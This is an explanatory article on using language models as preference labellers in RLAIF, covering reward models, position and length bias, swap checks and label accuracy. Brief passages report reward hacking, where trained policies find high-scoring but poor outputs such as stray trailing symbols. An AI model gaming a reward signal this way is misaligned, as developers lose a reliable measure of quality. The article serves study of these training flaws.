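# Language models as preference labellers: checking their labels and adding self-generated training data

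## How a language model labels preferences for training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, but predicting text well does not make it a good assistant. They therefore train it further, using some measure of how good its answers are. A program can check an answer in arithmetic. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or good advice, but most people can pick the better of two versions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the score that the first model learns to raise. Roboticists do the same with movements, since a good way of opening a drawer is similarly hard to put into a formula.

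Collecting the choices from people is slow and expensive. Since 2022 developers have also asked a language model to choose and trained on its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model that chooses is the labeller, the two options it compares are a pair, and its recorded answer is a preference label. Every later step depends on these labels, and many of them are wrong.

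### From a pair to a stored label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe their labelling in enough detail to follow one pair from start to finish. They worked at Google with PaLM 2, the company's 2023 language model, and one of their tasks was summarising Reddit posts. Each pair consists of two summaries of the same post. In one example, the post is about a friendship that has ended. One summary is short and to the point, and the other is a string of loosely connected complaints.

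The labeller's prompt begins with instructions. The short version tells the model to "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". A longer version first defines coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as a handbook for human raters would. One or more worked examples may follow. The post and the two summaries come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=" for the model to fill in the answer.

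A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a program can get the label without the labeller writing an answer. The program reads the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to one. If the labeller gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, dividing by 0.90 gives a label of 0.6 and 0.4. For the summaries, the team first had the labeller write out its reasoning and added that text to the prompt before reading the probabilities. They also repeated the whole procedure with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results, because labellers tend to favour one position in the prompt.

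A soft label keeps the labeller's probabilities, such as 0.6 to 0.4. A hard label keeps only the winner, so 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 1 to 0, and a narrow preference looks the same as an overwhelming one. A tie label gives each option 0.5, whether the labeller said it saw no difference or its probabilities happened to split evenly. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels because they carry more information than a bare winner. The probabilities add information only to the extent that they reflect how likely the labeller is to be right, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that a labeller which puts 0.6 on an option is right six times in ten.

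### From labels to a reward model

The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a post and one summary and returns a single number, the reward. The labels contain no such numbers, only comparisons. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of options A and B into a probability that A wins:

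$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then compares this probability with the label by means of the cross-entropy loss, where *y* is the share of the label that goes to A:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

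If a reward model currently scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.2, the gap of 1.0 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that A is preferred. The label then determines how training changes the scores.

| Label | *y* | Loss at a gap of 1.0 | Gap at which the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, A better | 1 | 0.31 | None: the loss keeps falling as A pulls ahead |
| Soft, 0.6 for A | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
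| Tie | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Hard, B better | 0 | 1.31 | None: the loss keeps falling as B pulls ahead |

Training changes the reward model to lower the loss, so the last column matters most. A hard label for A widens the gap without limit. The soft label narrows it from 1.0 towards 0.41, even though the label and the reward model both favour A, because the label gives A a lower probability than the reward model does. The strength of the push on the gap is the difference between the predicted probability and *y*, which is 0.27 for the hard label for A and 0.73, in the opposite direction, for the hard label for B. So if A really is the better summary, one mistaken hard label pushes nearly three times as hard as one correct one. The reward model can still come out right if the mistakes are scattered and correct labels sufficiently outnumber them, but it has no such protection against mistakes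 that all err in the same direction.

Each pair changes the reward model very little. The reward model learns from the roughly 92,000 comparisons in the summarisation data to score summaries that the labeller was never shown. In this set-up the labeller was the largest PaLM 2 model and the reward model was the smallest, so the training amounts to copying the large model's preferences into a small model that takes less compute to run.

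### From the reward model to the policy

The policy is the model that developers actually want to improve. Lee and colleagues started from a small PaLM 2 model that they had already trained on Reddit summaries, the supervised baseline. During reinforcement learning the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes the words of high-scoring summaries more likely. The quantity to maximise is

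$$(1-\beta)\,r(\text{summary}) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{baseline})$$

in which the second term measures how far the policy's word probabilities have drifted from those of the baseline. The team set β to 0.05. The penalty guards against reward hacking, where a policy finds outputs that score well and are not good. It did not guard perfectly: the trained policies often put stray full stops and other symbols at the end of a summary, possibly for this reason, and the researchers stripped them out before showing the summaries to human raters.

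The labeller takes no part in this last stage. Its labels, one for each pair, affect the policy only through the reward model. As the policy changes, its summaries become less like those in the labelled pairs, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues also tested a variant without a reward model, in which the labeller rates each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller assigns to each. With the same small labeller in both cases, human raters preferred the direct variant to the baseline 74% of the time, against 68% for the version with a reward model. The drawback of the direct variant is that the labeller has to run throughout training.

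### Where the practice came from

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea in 2022 as part of a method called Constitutional AI. In the first phase, as Anthropic describes it, a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles. In the second phase, a model applies those principles to choose the more harmless of two outputs, and reinforcement learning uses these choices in place of human ones. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. Because the method mixed labels from both sources, it did not show how a model's labels compare with people's when everything else is the same.

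The main result of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al.) is a comparison between a policy trained on model-written labels (RLAIF) and one trained on human labels (RLHF). Human raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of the supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When raters compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. In helpful dialogue, they preferred RLAIF to the baseline 63% of the time and RLHF 64% of the time. In a test of harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

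Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 and 161 characters against 132, and raters tend to like longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates over the baseline fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, so more than half of the apparent gain was associated with length. The policies trained on human and model labels still performed about equally well after the correction. This finding mattered to developers because they could now get a label for an estimated 6 cents instead of 67 (at 2023 prices).

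### What developers report now

Training reports from 2025 and 2026 describe released models trained with model-written preferences. The report closest to the recipe above is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, on the reasoning model R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model for helpfulness on pairs labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model. They queried the labeller four times about each pair, randomly assigning the answers to positions A and B, and averaged the four judgements. They kept only pairs whose averaged scores differed by more than 1, and kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs.

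DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics, code and logic, such as whether the final answer was correct. It used the preference reward only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because the team found that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking. Over all 1,700 steps, the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of that gain may reflect the test's similarity to the training signal, since the labeller's prompt also used the Arena-Hard format.

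When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude itself uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses", and that all of this data can be used to train future versions. Anthropic did not say what share of its preference data these rankings make up or how accurate they are.

Other developers have moved the comparison into reinforcement learning, as in the direct variant of RLAIF. They use a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one that reads two answers, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then places the pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The scale has no midpoint,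 so the final ranking cannot be a tie. For a later NVIDIA model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports comparing every pair of answers the policy samples for a prompt. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers, and 16 answers would need 120 comparisons.

According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the judge for the online retailer Shopee's CompassMax-V3 model replies A, B or TIE. When a reference answer exists, the policy earns a reward of 1 if its answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. A tie therefore counts as a win, whereas in the Bradley-Terry loss it pulls the two answers' scores together. The same label can affect the policy differently depending on how the developer converts it into a number.

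Some developers no longer collect labels at all. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), a post-training recipe, uses the term RLHF for training against a freely available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with no new human annotation. The human feedback is indirect, coming through the 26 million preference pairs used to train that reward model. People verified some of those annotations, and language models curated the rest under human guidance.

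### The same method for robot arms

Robot control is a useful second case because the simulator can compute how well a movement went. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-SaLLM-F, a pipeline for simulated robot arms, and tests it on eight tasks from MetaWorld, a standard benchmark. The tasks include pressing a button, opening a drawer and unlocking a door. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the preferences.

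A text model cannot watch an arm move, so a program lists the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target at each time step. A pair consists of two segments of ten steps each. The labeller reads a prompt explaining the goal, then judges whether the two movements differ in achieving it and which does better. It replies 1 or 2 to pick a segment, or 0 if it is unsure or sees no significant difference. A reply of 0 becomes a tie label of 0.5. Ten steps can give the labeller little evidence. In the first segment of a sample query from the button task, the gripper never touches the button, and its distance from it grows from about 0.36 to 0.39 units.

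The reward model scores single time steps here, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares sums over a segment:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(s^0_t) + \exp \sum_t r(s^1_t)}$$

where σ⁰ and σ¹ are the two segments and *s* is the state at each step. A label of 1 means that σ¹ wins. (The paper's prose has it the other way round, but its loss function only works with this reading.)

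Labelling and learning alternate, following an earlier algorithm called PEBBLE. At first the policy earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, which fills a store with varied movements. Every 5,000 steps, the program draws 20 pairs from this store, has them labelled, updates the reward model, and uses it to re-score everything in the store. The policy then continues learning from the new scores. Over 500,000 steps this makes 2,000 queries, and a full run cost about $2.19 in labeller fees. The pairs come from the policy's own attempts, whereas in the text pipeline they existed before training began. Early on, both movements in a pair tend to be bad, which makes them hard to tell apart. RL-SaLLM-F adds a swap check, which discards a pair if the labeller's answer changes with the order of the two movements, and has the labeller write imagined movements as extra training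 examples.

### What label accuracy is measured against

Label accuracy is the share of labels that agree with a reference, which for text is usually a set of human choices. Lee and colleagues turned each soft label into a hard one and counted how often it matched the human annotator's choice. For summaries, their best labeller reached 78.0%. They compared this with an earlier estimate that people agree with one another on the same dataset 73–77% of the time, and concluded that the labeller does well in absolute terms. The comparison somewhat favours the labeller, because the 78.0% covers only pairs on which the annotator was highly confident, which are presumably easier.

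Disagreement among people also limits any labeller's score. Suppose two annotators agree 75% of the time. A perfect labeller, which always gives the answer most people would give, would score at most about 85% against one annotator's choices if every pair is equally contentious. If half of the pairs are clear and half are toss-ups, it would score 75%. A score in the seventies may therefore reflect many mistakes or hardly any. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite lower agreement between annotators on two other widely used datasets, 66% and 63%. When they tested people for consistency on complex tasks, about a third of the repeated judgements did not match.

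This problem persists in more capable models. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched human choices around 70% of the time and one another around 80%. The models may share tastes that people do not have, or they may just be less erratic than individual annotators. Agreement rates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

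In robot simulations the reference is a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the true task reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the higher sum. Its labels are consistent, but it always picks a winner, even when the sums are 3.02 and 3.01, so a labeller that sensibly calls the two segments equal gets no credit. Tu and colleagues give this as one possible reason their labeller reached only about 70% accuracy, along with the limits of GPT-4o-mini. The task reward can also be poorly designed. In maze tasks the built-in reward was the straight-line distance to the goal, which can favour a position just behind a wall over one further along the right corridor. The researchers suspect this is why a policy trained directly on that reward did badly. A scripted teacher can test a labeller in simulation but can't replace one in practice, because it needs a programmer to have already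 written the reward that preference learning is meant to replace.

Even when measured against a fixed reference, a labeller's accuracy does not reliably predict how good the trained policy will be. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices 79.3% of the time and the one trained on model labels 74.2%, yet raters liked the two resulting policies equally. *R-Align* (2026) compared policies trained under two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but under RRM-32B the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

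## Why a single label is often wrong

Asking a labeller once about each pair and storing its answer takes the fewest queries. Tu and colleagues tried this on MetaWorld's Button Press task, replacing the scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini and leaving the rest of the PEBBLE algorithm unchanged. On average, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the scripted teacher's only 58.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The policy performed poorly throughout training.

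A label can be wrong because the two options barely differ, because the model is biased towards one position in the prompt, because it is too weak to judge the question, or because it favours something other than quality, such as length. Measuring these causes separately is useful because a check that catches one can miss another.

### Ambiguous pairs

In the Button Press task, most early pairs consist of two failures. Tu and colleagues give an example in which one movement is large and drifts upwards, while the other is smaller and goes to the left and back. Neither reaches the button. A person could compare them on smoothness or distance to the button, but would struggle to say which is better at pressing it. The researchers call this problem query ambiguity.

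The paper also includes a complete query from the same task, and its coordinates show how little information the labeller has. The two segments come from different attempts, and the button is in a slightly different place in each.

| | Gripper to button, first step | Gripper to button, last step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.03 further away |
| Movement 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 closer |

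Movement 1 is closer to the button at every step, but only movement 2 moves towards it. The prompt's criterion is which movement does better at achieving the goal, which leaves open whether position or direction should count for more. GPT-4o-mini chose movement 2 because it gradually approaches the button, and chose it again when the order was reversed. It also wrongly faulted movement 1 for staying far from the button, when movement 2 stays further away. Still, preferring the movement that makes progress is reasonable. A scripted teacher that rewards closeness at each step would prefer movement 1, so GPT-4o-mini's label would count as an error.

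Ambiguity also tends to perpetuate itself. Poor labels produce a poor reward model, the policy keeps failing, and the next batch of pairs is as hard to judge as the last. Tu and colleagues describe the opposite loop, in which an improving policy produces more varied movements, some of them successful, and so gives the labeller pairs that are easier to judge.

To measure how much a labeller's accuracy depends on the pair, researchers need pairs that differ by a known amount. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*SPEAR*, 2026) built such pairs by taking two frames from the same recorded demonstration of a robot task and varying the number of frames between them. The later frame should show more progress, so each pair has a right answer, and a wider gap makes it easier to see. They asked five open vision-language models (models that accept images as well as text), with between 8 and 78 billion parameters,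 which frame showed more progress. The prompt encouraged caution and let the models abstain.

| Frames apart | Abstained | Accuracy when they answered | Tasks in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 4 |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 4 |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 4 |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 3 |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 2 |

The trend also appears in the two tasks that every row covers, opening a drawer and pressing a button, so it is not only due to the last two rows covering fewer tasks. For these two tasks, the models' average abstention fell from 68.9% at the smallest gap, where the frames were nearly identical, to 28.3% at the largest, where they clearly differed. Average accuracy rose from 58.7%, little better than chance, to 99.7%.

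Abstention removed many, but not all, of the bad labels at the smallest gap. Out of 100 such pairs, the models answered roughly 24 and got about 9 of those wrong. At gaps of 11 to 20 frames they seem, if anything, to have been too cautious, since they declined to label two thirds of the pairs and were right on 97% of the rest.

A frame gap captures only one kind of ambiguity, though. Two neighbouring frames of a demonstration are hard to compare because they look alike. The two button movements above look very different, but they are hard to compare because nobody has said how to rank one kind of failure against another. A labeller that could detect smaller visual differences would help with the first problem but probably not with the second.

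If the labeller must always pick a winner, you cannot tell from its answers how many of the pairs were ambiguous. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model of judging. Suppose the forced choices on a pair split 60% for A and 40% for B. The underlying judgements might be 60% for A, 40% for B and no ties, or 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% ties, because removing the ties and rescaling gives the same 60 to 40 split. Any share of ties from zero to just under 100% fits these choices. In the paper's simulation, even after 1,000 comparisons, the error in the estimated tendency to tie was about ten times as large with forced choices as with labels that allowed ties.

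### Position bias

Position bias is easier to detect, because the order of the options doesn't affect which is better. The test shows the labeller each pair twice, once in each order. If the labeller picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different option each time, so its two labels contradict each other. The swap-flip rate is the share of pairs on which this happens.

The swap-flip rate also sets a minimum for the number of wrong labels, without any human reference. If one option really is better, a labeller that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. With a swap-flip rate of *F*, and accuracy *a* on the pairs where its two answers agree, the accuracy of a single forced-choice label in a random order is

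$$\text{accuracy} = (1-F)\,a + \frac{F}{2}$$

A labeller that flips on half of all pairs cannot exceed 75% accuracy, even if it labels every other pair correctly. The formula gives only an upper limit, because a labeller can be consistently wrong.

Lee and colleagues ran this test on three sizes of PaLM 2 in their 2024 comparison of RLAIF with RLHF. The large model chose the same position after the swap in 18% of cases, the small one in 21% and the extra-small one in 56%. The favoured position also differed by size. From these figures, position bias looked like a weakness of small models that developers would soon overcome.

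Results from 2026 do not support that. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries. They kept the summaries to similar lengths and required the judges to pick a winner. They ran everything twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after. Swap-flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. The table splits each rate by the position the judge chose in both orders.

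| Judge | Article first: chose 1st / 2nd both times | Article last: chose 1st / 2nd both times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |

A judge that chose at random would also flip on half of the pairs, but its flips would divide evenly between the two positions. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 53% of pairs when the article came first, and in almost all of those it chose whichever summary was shown first, so the flips came from a strong bias towards the first position rather than from random choice.

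Moving the article from first to last switched DeepSeek-V3.1's bias from the first summary to the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

Not all judges follow that pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested three on a different collection of summaries, always with the source text first. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first only once, so it strongly favoured the one further from the text. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, by 273 to 27, which matches the exception in the *Guardian* experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaned only slightly, 68 to 38, and in the opposite direction from DeepSeek-V3.1 under the same layout. A developer who changes the labeller or rearranges the prompt therefore has to measure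 the bias again.

The *BayesJudge* model also expresses the strength of the bias in the same units as a difference in quality. Let θ be the labeller's preference for option A on its merits and β its preference for whatever comes first. Ignoring ties, the log-odds of choosing A are

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \quad \text{(A shown first)}, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta \quad \text{(B shown first)}$$

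Adding the two equations isolates θ, and subtracting them isolates β. Using only one order gives one equation with two unknowns, so we can't tell whether the model preferred an option for its quality or its position. The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where negative values mean a preference for the second position. For two equally good summaries, these values imply odds in favour of the second of about 110 to 1, 3 to 1 and 5 to 4. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no bias.

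Position may decide the label mainly when the labeller has no better basis for choosing, which would make position bias partly a result of ambiguity. Zarei and colleagues favour this explanation, but their evidence for it is indirect. The pairs on which judges flipped were hardly more similar in wording than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 on a scale where 1 means identical. They note that all of their pairs were similar, since every summary covered the same article at the same length, which left little variation to detect. Similarity in wording is also only a rough measure of similarity in quality.

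Labellers that compare images have the same problem. Wu and colleagues first used a prompt from an earlier robot-training method, and their labeller disproportionately favoured the later candidate. It also attributed features of one image to the other. Text labellers might make this error too, but it is easier to spot in pictures. Both problems largely disappeared when the model analysed each candidate separately before comparing them.

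### Order effects with only one text

Scoring one answer at a time removes the effect of answer order, but the order of items in the prompt's lists can still affect the score. This remaining effect matters for training methods that turn a judge's scores into rewards, such as the direct variant of RLAIF.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models with rubrics, which are written descriptions of what each score means. They rotated the descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in every position. With five possible scores, an unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B's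 picks were close to even.

Many rubrics ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, and the order in which the criteria are listed also affects the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion that the researchers tested. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

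Shifts of this kind can change which answer scores highest. The researchers had judges score four answers to each prompt, first with the score descriptions always in the same order and then with the order rotated. The top-scoring answer changed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. This happened even with GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no overall bias. Some of these changes were probably between answers with nearly equal scores, where choosing one over the other would make little difference.

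### Labeller size

In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the extra-small PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time, the small one 73.8% and the large one 78.0%. Their method averages the results from both orders of each pair, which already corrects for some position bias, so the remaining disagreement must also have other causes.

Replacing the large labeller with the extra-small one lowered label accuracy by 15 points but lowered the trained policy's win rate over the baseline by only 3 points, from 71% to 68%. One would expect this if most of the additional mistakes were scattered.

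Tu and colleagues saw the same trend in robot control when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o on a drawer-opening task. Label accuracy and the trained policy both improved. GPT-4o also labelled more pairs as equal, which suggests that part of its advantage came from guessing less often. The researchers still recommended GPT-4o-mini, since GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much for the same amount of text.

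Larger or newer models are not reliably less biased. Xu and colleagues found more position bias in Gemma-3-27B than in Gemma-3-12B at every rubric length they tried. In the *Guardian* experiment, GPT-5-mini flipped slightly more often than the older GPT-4o-mini when the article came last (49% against 46%). The relationship between size and position bias in PaLM 2 seems specific to that family or generation of models.

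### Length

Labellers also tend to prefer longer answers. Zarei and colleagues gave the four summarising models a word limit, but many of the first drafts missed the target length. When the judges compared these drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the time, and the average difference in length was 13 or 14 words. Zarei and colleagues then had each model revise its summaries until they were about a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although the average difference was now about one word.

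A large part of what looked like a preference for better summaries went away once the lengths were equal. But not all of the original 74% is bias, because a longer summary has room for more facts and a reader may reasonably prefer it for that reason. The revisions also changed the content of the summaries, so the fall from 74% to 57% does not measure bias alone.

The same researchers looked for self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own writing, which would be a serious problem when a model labels its own outputs. GPT-OSS-120b was both a summariser and a judge in their experiment. It gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 percentage points of the rate the other three judges gave them. The test covered only one model and would have missed a small effect.

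### Random and systematic error

When a developer sends a labeller the same prompt many times, the answers may vary. Occasional departures from the labeller's usual answer are random error. If the usual answer is wrong, the error is systematic, and asking again will usually produce the same mistake.

Taking the majority of a labeller's repeated answers helps with some pairs and harms others. If the labeller gives the right answer to a pair 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers will be right about 98% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. In both cases about 60% of the answers agree, so the level of agreement doesn't show whether the majority is right.

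Zarei and colleagues sent their judges identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles to measure how much their answers varied. The table compares this variation with the effect of reversing the order of the summaries for the same articles. In both cases, the article came last in the prompt and the judges had to choose a winner.

| Judge | Answers that changed on an identical repeat | Pairs that flipped when the order was reversed |
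|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

If order made no difference, reversing it would be the same as repeating the question, and the two columns would match. For GPT-4o-mini they differ widely, because its answers hardly ever changed on a repeat but nearly half of them depended on the order. For GPT-OSS-120b, ordinary variation between calls is large enough to account for more than half of the flips. A developer who saw only the swap-flip rates might conclude that these two judges had the same fault to different degrees.

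The same is true of rubric scores. Xu and colleagues found that averaging ten scores, each with the rubric's descriptions in a different order, improved agreement with human scores for some judges. Averaging ten scores with the descriptions in the same order produced only 8% of that improvement. Those tests used a temperature of zero, which adds the least randomness to a model's choice of words, so repeated answers were nearly identical. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but left the position bias about as strong.

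A labeller can repeat the same error on one pair, yet its errors can still be scattered across a whole dataset. If a program assigns the options to positions at random, a labeller that always favours the second position will help the better option about as often as the worse one. The reward model scores one output at a time, without its position in the labeller's prompt, so it cannot learn the position preference. The wrong labels weaken its training but don't push it in a consistent direction. Randomizing positions doesn't remove a preference for long answers, and the reward model can detect length from the output itself. It can therefore learn to reward length, and the policy can then learn to write more.

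Ambiguous pairs can produce either kind of error. A labeller that cannot distinguish the options may switch between them, or it may choose by position and give the same answer every time. It may also consistently apply one defensible reading of the question, as GPT-4o-mini did with the two button movements. It chose the same movement in both orders, so reversing the order did not reveal that the scripted teacher might disagree.

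## Asking again with the two options swapped

The test that measures position bias can also filter labels as a program collects them. This swap check has four steps:

1. Show the labeller option X first and option Y second, and record which option it chooses.
2. In a fresh query, show Y first and X second, and record the choice again.
3. If both answers name the same option, store it as the winner.
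4. If they don't, the pair has failed the check, and a further rule decides what happens to it.

The program has to check that both answers pick the same option, whose number changes after the swap. In the button query from RL-SaLLM-F, GPT-4o-mini output 2 and then, after the swap, 1. Both answers referred to the same movement, so the pair passed.

Repeating the query in the same order is no substitute, as a few imaginary labellers show.

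| Labeller | Passes a repeat in the same order | Passes a swap | Accuracy of the labels that pass the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | None pass |
| Picks the first option 90% of the time, whatever it contains | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer option | 100% | 100% | However often longer is better |

The labeller in the top row gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated, but contradicts itself whenever the options are swapped. GPT-4o-mini behaved somewhat like this with the *Guardian* summaries. Swapping the options works less well for detecting the other two faults. Half the labels from the labeller that tosses a coin pass the check, and they are no better than the ones that fail. The check does not detect a preference for length at all.

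If the labeller can declare a tie, it may call a pair equal in one order and pick a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues count this as a separate kind of disagreement. In their test with the article first, giving GPT-5-mini the option to answer "Equal" cut outright reversals from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8%. But the model answered "Equal" in exactly one order on another 26.4%, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. A program that treats every mismatch as a failure would have lost more pairs with the tie option than without it.

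### Discarding, averaging or storing a tie

RL-SaLLM-F discards a pair if the labeller's answers in the two orders disagree. Read literally, its rule stores a label only when both answers pick the same movement, so it also discards a pair that the labeller calls equal in both orders.

In RLAIF, Lee and colleagues average the two answers and keep every pair. Suppose the labeller gives summary X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The labeller prefers X in the first order but the other summary in the second, so its hard choices would fail a swap check, but the average is a soft label of 0.6 for X. A labeller that always puts 0.8 on the first position gives X 0.8 and then 0.2, which averages to 0.5.

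The remaining possibility is to store a tie. If the labeller gives only hard answers, this is the same as averaging, since one vote for each option averages to 0.5. The two methods differ only if the program can access the labeller's probabilities.

What to do when the two orders give different results can depend on what the label is for. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use the same judge, called Rubric-ARM, in two ways. To build a dataset for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, they keep only the pairs where the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. In online reinforcement learning, every answer the policy samples needs a reward, so they can't drop the inconsistent cases. Instead, the judge compares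 each answer with a reference answer in both orders, and the reward is the fraction of the two comparisons that the answer wins (0, ½ or 1). If the judge chose purely by position, every answer would earn ½. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, so these equal rewards would provide no training signal, but they wouldn't bias the policy either.

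A tie label in Bradley-Terry training pulls the two scores together, so it isn't neutral in this way. Tu and colleagues considered storing failed pairs as ties but discarded them instead. They report that early in training the labeller had difficulty telling the movements apart and produced many hallucinated labels. They also report that including such pairs harmed the reward model and that discarding them made its training more efficient, but they give no figures for this comparison.

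If the labeller decides a pair by position and the program asks only once, in a random order, the label is right half of the time, so on average it pushes the two scores towards each other. A stored tie has the same average effect without the randomness, so storing ties removes some of the noise in unchecked labels but still pulls the scores together. On the Button Press task, RL-SaLLM-F discarded 36.7% of pairs and reached 72.3% accuracy. If that accuracy describes the kept pairs, and all pairs were alike, a reward model trained only on the kept pairs would converge to a score gap of about 0.96 between the better movement and the worse one. Adding the discarded pairs as ties would reduce the gap to about 0.58.

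Smaller gaps do no harm if they all shrink by the same proportion and the training algorithm allows for it. Failures that cluster are more likely to cause trouble. If the labeller fails mostly on clumsy early attempts, tie labels train the reward model to score all clumsy attempts equally, just when the policy needs a reward that distinguishes the slightly better ones. But some pairs are equal, and a tie is the correct label for them. A reward model trained without such pairs gets no direct evidence that it should score their options alike.

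### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Tu and colleagues report label accuracy for RL-SaLLM-F with and without the check on four tasks, averaged over five training runs. Labels were more accurate with the check on all four. The last column of the table is not in their paper and is explained below.

| Task | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Pairs discarded | Calculated accuracy of a single answer in the checked runs |
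|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 63.06% | 72.30% | 36.70% | 64.1% |
| Door Open | 60.07% | 65.21% | 37.89% | 59.4% |
| Door Unlock | 66.29% | 71.66% | 34.14% | 64.3% |
| Handle Pull | 61.13% | 67.73% | 37.42% | 61.1% |

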